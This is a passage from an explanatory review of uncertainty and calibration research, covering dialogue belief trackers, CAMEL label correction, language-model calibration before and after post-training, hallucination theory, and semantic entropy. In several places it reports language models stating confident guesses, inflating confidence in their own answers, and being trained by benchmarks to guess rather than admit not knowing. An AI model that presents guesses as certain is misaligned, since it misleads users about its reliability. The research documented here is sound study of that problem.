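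The distilled trackers give a more cautious estimate, with gains of 4.2 and 5.4 points, both of which the paper reports as statistically significant. If the conversations were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups of 550 would be about 5.6 points, which is larger than either gain. But each person tried both systems in a pair, and a test that accounts for this can detect smaller differences.

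The trial also does not show which uncertainty measure helped. The 5.4-point gain came from adding confidence and knowledge uncertainty together, and the trial did not test a distilled tracker with confidence alone. Van Niekerk and colleagues found that total uncertainty worked best in simulation and knowledge uncertainty worked best with people. They suspect that real requests are more ambiguous, so reporting knowledge uncertainty separately is more useful. But their comparison involves two different trackers. In simulation, the one tracker that supplied both measures did slightly better with knowledge uncertainty (85.2%) than with total uncertainty (84.8%).

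### Saving and correcting labels

Uncertainty estimates can also help developers collect training data for a dialogue system. Labelling a conversation requires choosing a value for every slot at every turn, and crowd workers make mistakes. *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (Van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues, 2023) presents CAMEL, a method in which people provide only the labels that the tracker is uncertain about.

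CAMEL first trains a tracker on a small labelled set, which was 5% of the MultiWOZ conversations in the experiment. It then works in rounds:

1. The tracker processes the unlabelled conversations, and CAMEL selects those in which its confidence in at least one slot at one turn falls below a threshold.
2. Experts label only the uncertain slots in these conversations. The tracker's own predictions serve as labels for the rest.
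3. The tracker trains again on the enlarged set.

A separate small network produces the confidence used in the first step. It learns to predict whether the value predicted for a slot is correct. Its inputs are the probability of the predicted value, the total uncertainty and the knowledge uncertainty, for that slot and for all the other slots at that turn. On MultiWOZ, this confidence had an ECE of 9.65%, compared with 17.21% for an established method that relies on knowledge uncertainty alone.

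The tracker reached 95% of its fully trained performance using 16% of the expert labels. The labels came from the existing dataset instead of live experts, so the experiment measured the saving in labels, not in working time. CAMEL needed as many conversations as the other methods but less labelling within each one, which is useful to a company with plenty of recorded calls and few people to label them.

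Repeatedly training an ensemble of ten trackers takes a lot of computing. The full procedure took 1,000 GPU hours, nearly half of them for the ensemble itself. As an alternative, van Niekerk and colleagues attached a Dirichlet meta-model to a single trained tracker. The meta-model is a small network that takes the outputs of the tracker's internal layers as input and produces the α values of a Dirichlet distribution, which are used to calculate the total and knowledge uncertainty. It is typically less than 5% of the tracker's size and accounts for about 15% to 20% of the computation per prediction.

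A meta-model of this kind usually trains towards a fixed starting distribution, which tends to make its uncertainty estimates similar for easy and difficult inputs. Van Niekerk and colleagues replaced this distribution with the one that the previous round's model had produced for the same input. Only the first round needed a small ensemble. The method saved about as many labels as the full ensemble, but joint goal accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower because a single tracker made the predictions.

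Another version of CAMEL looks for mistakes in existing human labels. A second confidence network estimates the probability that a human label is right. To give it examples of errors, the researchers put wrong labels into part of the data and trained another tracker on the result. This second tracker has learned to accept wrong labels, so a label is suspect when the two trackers disagree on it. The first tracker's prediction replaces the human label if the tracker's confidence in it is higher than the estimated confidence in the label.

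In one MultiWOZ conversation, a user asked for moderately priced Chinese food, but the annotation included a booking for Tuesday that the user had not mentioned. The label "Tuesday" had a confidence of only 11%, so it was replaced with "not mentioned", which had 72%. Correcting the whole dataset this way and retraining raised the ensemble's joint goal accuracy from 61.6% to 63.3% on a test set that other researchers had corrected by hand. TripPy, a tracker that copies values from the conversation and was not used to make the corrections, improved from 64.5% to 66.0%.

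These corrections came from a tracker that had finished training. When van Niekerk and colleagues let the tracker correct labels during the labelling rounds, accuracy fell to 37.3%. CAMEL has people label the slots that the tracker cannot yet predict well, so the tracker's corrections at that stage replaced good labels with guesses. The researchers hope that a refined version could also filter out biases and misinformation, but their experiments cover only annotation errors.

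### A first test on generated text

Van Niekerk and colleagues also applied CAMEL to German-to-English translation, where the output is a sentence rather than a list of slots. They used an ensemble of ten small T5 models, which are language models that turn one text into another. The ensemble estimated its confidence in each word before producing it. If the confidence was too low, a larger translation model, used in place of a human expert, supplied the word, and the ensemble continued from there. In one example, the ensemble produced "The", received "drunks" from the larger model and completed the sentence with "interrupted the event".

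With less than 60% of the word labels, the system matched a model trained on all of them. The experiment took 2,500 GPU hours, about 40% for training the ten models and about half for the simulated annotation. Even CAMEL's confidence network had an ECE of 26.74% on translation, nearly three times its error on dialogue. This may be partly because several different words can be right at most points in a translation. Translation is a relatively constrained form of text generation, because the German sentence determines what the output has to mean.

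### Better probabilities or a trained policy

The 2021 simulations help isolate the effect of better calibration because they compare trackers that differ in calibration but give their policies the same kind of information. When the policy received only confidence, success was 83.3% with the single SetSUMBT tracker, 83.8% with the tracker distilled from the average and 84.1% with the one distilled from the distribution. Halving the calibration error therefore came with a gain of less than one percentage point, whereas giving the policy confidence from even the poorly calibrated single tracker had added 4.6 points.

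Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. A policy that learns by trial and error needs the tracker's confidence to be lower when the tracker is wrong (discrimination), but it does not need a confidence of 0.9 to mean that the tracker is right 90% of the time (calibration). If acting at 0.9 often leads to the wrong hotel, those actions earn less reward and the policy learns to ask a question instead.

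The policy also needs training on the kind of beliefs it will later receive. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained one policy on the correct labels from the recorded conversations and another on a tracker's imperfect predictions for the same conversations. Before any reinforcement learning, and with that tracker supplying the beliefs, the first policy succeeded in 36.5% of simulated conversations and the second in 46.1%.

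Label correction depends more directly on good probabilities than dialogue success does. CAMEL compares the outputs of two confidence networks to decide whether to keep or replace a label, and no later training compensates if one of them is overconfident. The dialogue gains came mostly from policies that had learned what to do when confidence was low, so a language model with well-calibrated confidence would still need similar training before its users had more successful conversations.

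## How training on unlabelled text and post-training affect calibration

A belief tracker is trained on labelled data, so its probabilities directly estimate which values are correct. A language model's token probabilities can also indicate whether an answer is correct, but how informative they are depends on the training text and on post-training.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

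Next-token training minimises the negative log-likelihood, often shortened to log loss, with the token that actually came next as the right label. Suppose the text contains many sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", of which 70% continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of q and "Sydney" the rest, the average loss at that point is:

average loss = −0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

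| Probability of "Canberra" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, which is its frequency in the text. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss slightly on sentences with "Canberra" but raises it much more on sentences with "Sydney". Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, without anyone labelling a sentence as right or wrong.

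Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were trained on the same loss as language models but still became overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference in calibration to when developers stop training. Developers of classifiers mostly care about the share of wrong labels, and often keep training while the log loss on held-out examples worsens. Developers of language models monitor the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

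Early measurements fitted this account. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that base models' probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question were often well calibrated, and that larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. Its two charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model less so. Both studies measured the probability of a single token, the letter of the chosen option.

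### Matching the text and matching the truth

Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. For example, if the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in 80% of the relevant sentences in the training text, and the fact that they use the whole brain appears in the other 20%, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the text, but on a test of a thousand such myths, its confidence would be 80% and its accuracy zero.

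A model that matches its training text can also be underconfident. If 70% of texts name the right capital for every country, the model's top answer is always right, but the model gives it a probability of only 70%. For the model to be calibrated to the truth, the majority answer must be right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of texts agree. Minimising log loss does not ensure this. The condition is more likely to hold for quiz questions with published answer keys than for folk beliefs about health.

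*Innovation* (2026) describes the same limit in an influential mathematical theory of hallucination by Kalai and Vempala. In that theory, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a myth that Wikipedia repeated would count as a fact. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar exception to their theory. They would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from much of the training text.

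### From tokens to meanings

A model can be calibrated for the next token without being calibrated for whole answers, since the probability of one answer is spread over all its wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy, discussed later, relies on similar groups.

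Their explanation of why such confidence might be calibrated has three steps, with different amounts of support.

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer, so that the probabilities add up to 60%, would reduce the average loss on the choice of answer from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

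The second step is to assume that training makes every improvement the model could easily learn. Earlier researchers have proved only weaker versions of this assumption.

The third step concerns which improvements are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make "Paris" answers less likely only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that lead there, beginning with the first. Before it writes anything, it therefore needs an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model has such estimates at each token, but this does not prove that a model will learn it during training.

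The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise log loss, or when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer at the start of a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, all open-ended. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

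One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on example answers, and a version that had then also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The second version, still trained on log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the type of post-training affects calibration, though the comparison covers only one model family.

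Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, even though it often had only a modest lead over the others.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the third step more directly. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. Where the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be well calibrated. This result is a correlation on one set of school mathematics problems, and they still call the full mechanism a conjecture. The conjecture applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and the confidence it concerns takes 50 answers to measure.

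### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A base model whose training data doesn't include a person's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving every date about the same probability, 1 in 365. But it has to pick one date when it writes, and "3 July" reads the same whether its probability was 0.003 or 0.99. A model can therefore make false statements that sound certain even when its token probabilities are not overconfident. An uncertainty estimate based on those probabilities would work in such a case, because they contain the uncertainty that the wording leaves out.

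Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token training makes some of these errors unavoidable for base models. Their proof turns any language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of plausible errors). They test it on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half randomly chosen errors, and show that:

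share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model assigns to the statements that the classifier accepts with their total probability in the training text. Training on log loss keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce the loss. If nobody can tell valid statements from invalid ones in some subject, a calibrated model has to make errors when writing about it.

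No pattern links a person to a birthday. For facts of this kind, the proof gives a minimum error rate based on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample appear exactly once, about 20% of those that come up later will be new. A base model should therefore be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

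The exact bound subtracts several corrections, which matter when there is little data. With 365 possible dates, a 20% share of single mentions and a perfectly calibrated model, the error rate must be at least about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text to lead to more errors, because models also copy its mistakes. Their theory covers this copying only informally, so it explains wrong birthdays better than it explains the myth about the brain.

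The proof also does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated to the training text, in which people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday. Some loss of calibration to that text is therefore worth accepting for honest answers, and a rise in δ after post-training would not by itself be a fault.

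### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The nine include Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming.

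They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above the target.

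The mathematics describes the best strategy for someone taking the test, but it doesn't measure how much of models' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores. A model can also guess without being overconfident. For example, it could answer "3 July" to every question of this kind and add that it is 0.3% sure, which would score well on the usual tests and be perfectly calibrated.

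The reward itself explains overconfidence more directly. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, another has a 30% chance, and training gives 1 point for a right answer. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training with log loss would have kept q at 0.7, but training on this reward pushes it to 1, while accuracy stays at 70%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two further causes from earlier research. The reward models that stand in for human judges can score confident replies higher whether or not they are right, and training on preferences can make the model less likely to give alternative answers that may be correct.

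### Measuring the effect of post-training

Post-training usually introduces a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format, so the template, rather than post-training, might have caused the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects. They ran six models on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and read the token probability of each option letter. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options.

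| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Average | 6.2% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

The average calibration error rose by 16 percentage points, of which post-training accounts for 13 and the template for 3. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

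Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree, concluding in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training improves calibration. They compared 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked each model to explain its reasoning briefly, choose an option, state its confidence from 0 to 100 and hedge its wording if unsure. They then derived three confidence scores from each response, one from the token probabilities, one from the stated number and one from the hedging, which another language model rated.

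Their full results support the conclusion for stated confidence but contradict it for token probabilities. The study includes six sizes of Qwen3 in three forms: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model in a mode that reasons at length before answering. Averaging over the six sizes gives:

| Qwen3, average of six sizes | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | AUROC, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence |
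|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49% | 36% | 0.57 | 45% | 0.60 |
| Post-trained | 51% | 41% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.66 |
| Post-trained, reasoning mode | 73% | 16% | 0.78 | 20% | 0.72 |

Ordinary post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities and improved that of stated confidence at all six model sizes. Discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones as measured by AUROC, improved for stated confidence at every size and for token probabilities at five of the six. Post-training can therefore make a model's probabilities more informative about which answers are correct even as it makes them less well calibrated. Corrections such as temperature scaling fix poor calibration more easily than poor ranking.

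The base models' error of 36% is not directly comparable with the 6% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because the two studies use different probabilities. Tao and colleagues average over every token of the response, including the explanation, so their measure mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. If 49 routine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the option letter has 0.4, the measure gives a confidence of 0.97. A language model's "token probability" can therefore mean its confidence in an answer or the fluency of a paragraph, and only the first resembles a classifier's confidence.

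### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the post-trained models to judge answers. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a stated phrase from "very low" to "very high".

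Confidence was higher for the assistant's answers than for the user's under all three methods, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The expected calibration error was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The authors call this ownership bias. The better-known tendency of chatbots to agree with their users would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

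The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, showed it on MMLU, where calibration error rose by 8 to 11 points depending on the method.

The remedy that follows from the test is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining, and it needs no access to the model's internals if the model states its confidence in its reply.

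The models were less overconfident about the user's answers than about the assistant's, but still quite overconfident. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's.

The main experiment may also make the remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and any change that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the calibration error. Their plots show no clear separation between the confidence in right and wrong answers. Testing discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would show whether moving the answer helps a user find the mistakes.

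This design also explains why stated confidence was worse after post-training here but better in the 80-model study. Tao and colleagues asked each model only about the option it had chosen, whereas here the models also had to reject options they would not have picked, which they often failed to do.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed three models from 2024 ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5% with ordinary stated confidence to 16.1% with this method. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4% to 17.1%. The method lowers confidence on easy subjects as well as hard ones, and a single estimate for ten questions cannot identify which answers are wrong.

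### How stated confidence varies with difficulty and reasoning

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these studies, so their figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. For models up to 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on stated confidence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%.

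That gap of 9 points depends heavily on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any motive to appear competent, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

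Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

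The five models sold as reasoning models were far better calibrated on this test than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 3.7% compared with 15.0%, although their predictions were only slightly more accurate. The stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 averaged 54.1%, and its predictions would have been right 54.2% of the time. For Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model from Anthropic, stated confidence averaged 79.8%, but its predictions would have been right only 53.0% of the time. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

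The two groups differ in age and size as well as in reasoning, and some models' training data may have included the life tables. The Qwen3 results are better evidence on reasoning because they compare two modes of the same model. The 32-billion-parameter version reduced its stated-confidence error from 22.8% to 9.9% when it reasoned at length. However, part of this gain may be an artefact of excluding responses. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, and reasoning models often ran out of space before finishing. If these were mostly hard questions, dropping them would have made reasoning models look more accurate and less overconfident than they are. The largest Qwen3 model has an accuracy of 88% in the full results but only 67% in the paper's discussion, a difference that would make sense if the second figure counted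 unfinished responses as wrong.

Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to use. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", it assigns almost all the probability to C as the next option letter, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence and found that this effect undermined the comparison. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, the two kinds of confidence had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. A classifier produces a probability without first writing out its answer. To get an equivalent estimate from a reasoning model, a developer has to ask for a stated confidence or sample the whole chain of reasoning several times and compare the final answers.

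## Measuring uncertainty when the answer is free text

Sampled answers are easy to compare when each is an option letter, but free-text answers can be worded differently and still mean the same thing. Estimating uncertainty from them first requires a rule for which answers count as the same.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier has a fixed set of possible answers, while a language model has a practically unlimited one. The prompt also sets the task, so the same model may answer a quiz question and then translate a letter.

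### The probability of a whole answer

The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

sequence probability = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × … × P(last token | question, all earlier tokens)

An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.35 and a fifty-token answer about 0.005. "Paris" therefore tends to look more certain than "The capital of France is Paris", although both make the same claim.

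Length normalisation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up:

length-normalised log probability = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

Converted back from logarithms, this gives 0.9 for all three answers. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalisation relies on long answers being on average no more uncertain than short ones, which isn't always true. It can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. The earlier example of 49 routine tokens at 0.99 and an option letter at 0.4 has a sequence probability of 0.24, but a normalised probability of 0.97.

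Neither score describes the alternatives that the model might have given, unlike a classifier's entropy, which adds up a term for every class. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, far too many to add up.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out approximations for models that write one token at a time. Andrey Malinin also co-wrote the 2021 study that gave uncertainty estimates to a dialogue policy. One of the approximations samples S answers and averages their normalised log probabilities:

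entropy ≈ −(1 ÷ S) × Σ (1 ÷ length of answer s) × log P(answer s), for s from 1 to S

Malinin and Gales tested uncertainty measures on translation and speech recognition, using several models trained for each task. One score used only the probabilities of the tokens the system wrote. Another used the entropy at each position, as for a classifier, which also counts the tokens the system could have written but did not. To compare the scores, they replaced outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how fast the quality rose. A result of 0% means the score ranked the outputs no better than a random order would, and 100% means it ranked them perfectly.

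| Task | Entropy at each position | Probability of the written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, clean recordings of books | 61.2% | 65.9% |
| Translation, English to German | 28.1% | 45.8% |
| Translation, English to French | 25.9% | 39.0% |

The classifier's measure did worse on all three tasks, and the gap was much larger on translation. At many points in a translation, several words are acceptable, and entropy counts that choice as uncertainty. This matters less in speech recognition, where there is only one correct transcription.

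### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues proposed to measure entropy over meanings instead of wordings. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. It reads them together with the question, because "Paris" on its own does not state anything.
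3. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning c) × log₂ P(meaning c), summed over all groups c

A simpler version uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial chatbots that do not provide token probabilities.

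Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" ten times, in ten different wordings. Eight of the answers mean Mary Shelley and two mean Bram Stoker. Each wording has a share of 0.1, so the entropy over wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives:

semantic entropy = −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

Entropy over wordings would be the same if all ten answers meant Shelley, or if they named ten different authors:

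| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings, one meaning | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Ten wordings, two meanings (eight and two) | 3.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Ten wordings, ten meanings | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| One wording, repeated ten times | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy uses the same formula as classifiers, but it builds a new list of classes for each question from the model's own answers. To group the answers into classes, Kuhn and colleagues used a classifier, DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled sentence pairs to choose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". They checked 300 of the sampled answers by hand and found the grouping 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and each takes less time than the main model needs to write one token. Most of the extra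 computation comes from generating ten answers instead of one.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the classifier's uncertainty measure and classifies it as data uncertainty, because knowledge uncertainty is usually defined as disagreement between models and here there is only one model. In practice, though, high semantic entropy often comes from missing knowledge. For example, a model that has never learned Adam Kalai's birthday spreads its answers over many dates, although only one is correct.

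The birthday example also shows a limit of building the list from samples. If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, the entropy is 8.5 bits, but an estimate from ten sampled answers cannot exceed 3.32 bits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, cites a 2026 result by McCabe and colleagues that both common ways of estimating semantic entropy underestimate it.

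Mutual entailment can also be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method split the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Several later methods replace these all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity between answers.

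### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, the AUROC was 0.77.

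Much of this came from grouping the answers by meaning alone. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

The result also depended on the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the answers are the same, and at a high one they are more varied but less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 worked best. Earlier researchers had tested ordinary entropy at 1.0, which Kuhn and colleagues believe made it look weaker than it was.

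Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The answers were about a sentence long. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The table gives the average over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
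| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. Asking the model to judge its own answer worked better in larger models, so Farquhar and colleagues thought this method might catch up with semantic entropy in more capable ones.

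These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show whether a model is overconfident. An entropy of 0.72 bits is not a probability of being right. Kuhn and colleagues considered calibration impractical to measure for free text, because it would require adding up the probability of every possible wording of the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues' 50-answer method avoids this problem by using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence, which would be 0.8 in the Mary Shelley example.

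Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores that describe a particular answer from scores that describe the question. Semantic entropy describes the question, so it is still 0.72 bits if the reply on the screen is "Bram Stoker", even though only 20% of the samples agree with that reply. A system that warns users about individual answers would do better to use the share of samples that agree with the answer shown.

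### Answers that make many claims

A biography or a page of travel advice has no single meaning to compare. Sampling it again would not help much, because a second biography might describe the person's family where the first described their career. That difference would reflect the order of the facts, not the model's uncertainty about them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke the text into claims. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and the researchers extracted 150 claims and labelled each as true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer, such as "Where was she born?" for "She was born in Leeds". GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over its questions.

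This method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes far more computation. A biography with seven claims needs at least 21 additional answers, even with one question per claim.

The third premise of the argument for transfer was that the uncertainty is about an identifiable answer. This holds for short factual questions, and developers can extend it to longer factual text if they have the resources to check each claim, but it does not hold for everything people ask of a language model. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model answered an opinion question in many different wordings but always took the same position. Low semantic entropy then means that the model is consistent, but there is no right answer to check its confidence against. Two jokes on the same theme would count as different meanings, and the number of meanings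 would not measure whether either joke was funny.

### Reading the model's internal state

Before a language model computes token probabilities, it represents the text so far as hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Like other small classifiers, it needs labelled examples, in this case answers marked right or wrong. It also needs access to the model's internals.

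Probes can use information that the text of an answer does not contain. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how often the model gives each meaning, and each step discards information. Liang and colleagues tested how much of the discarded information helps predict errors. They trained classifiers on features of 20 sampled answers grouped by meaning, then added token probabilities, then hidden states, and finally the contributions that individual parts of the network make to those states. The table gives the AUROC for the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). PopQA is another set of factual questions, and MMLU is multiple choice.

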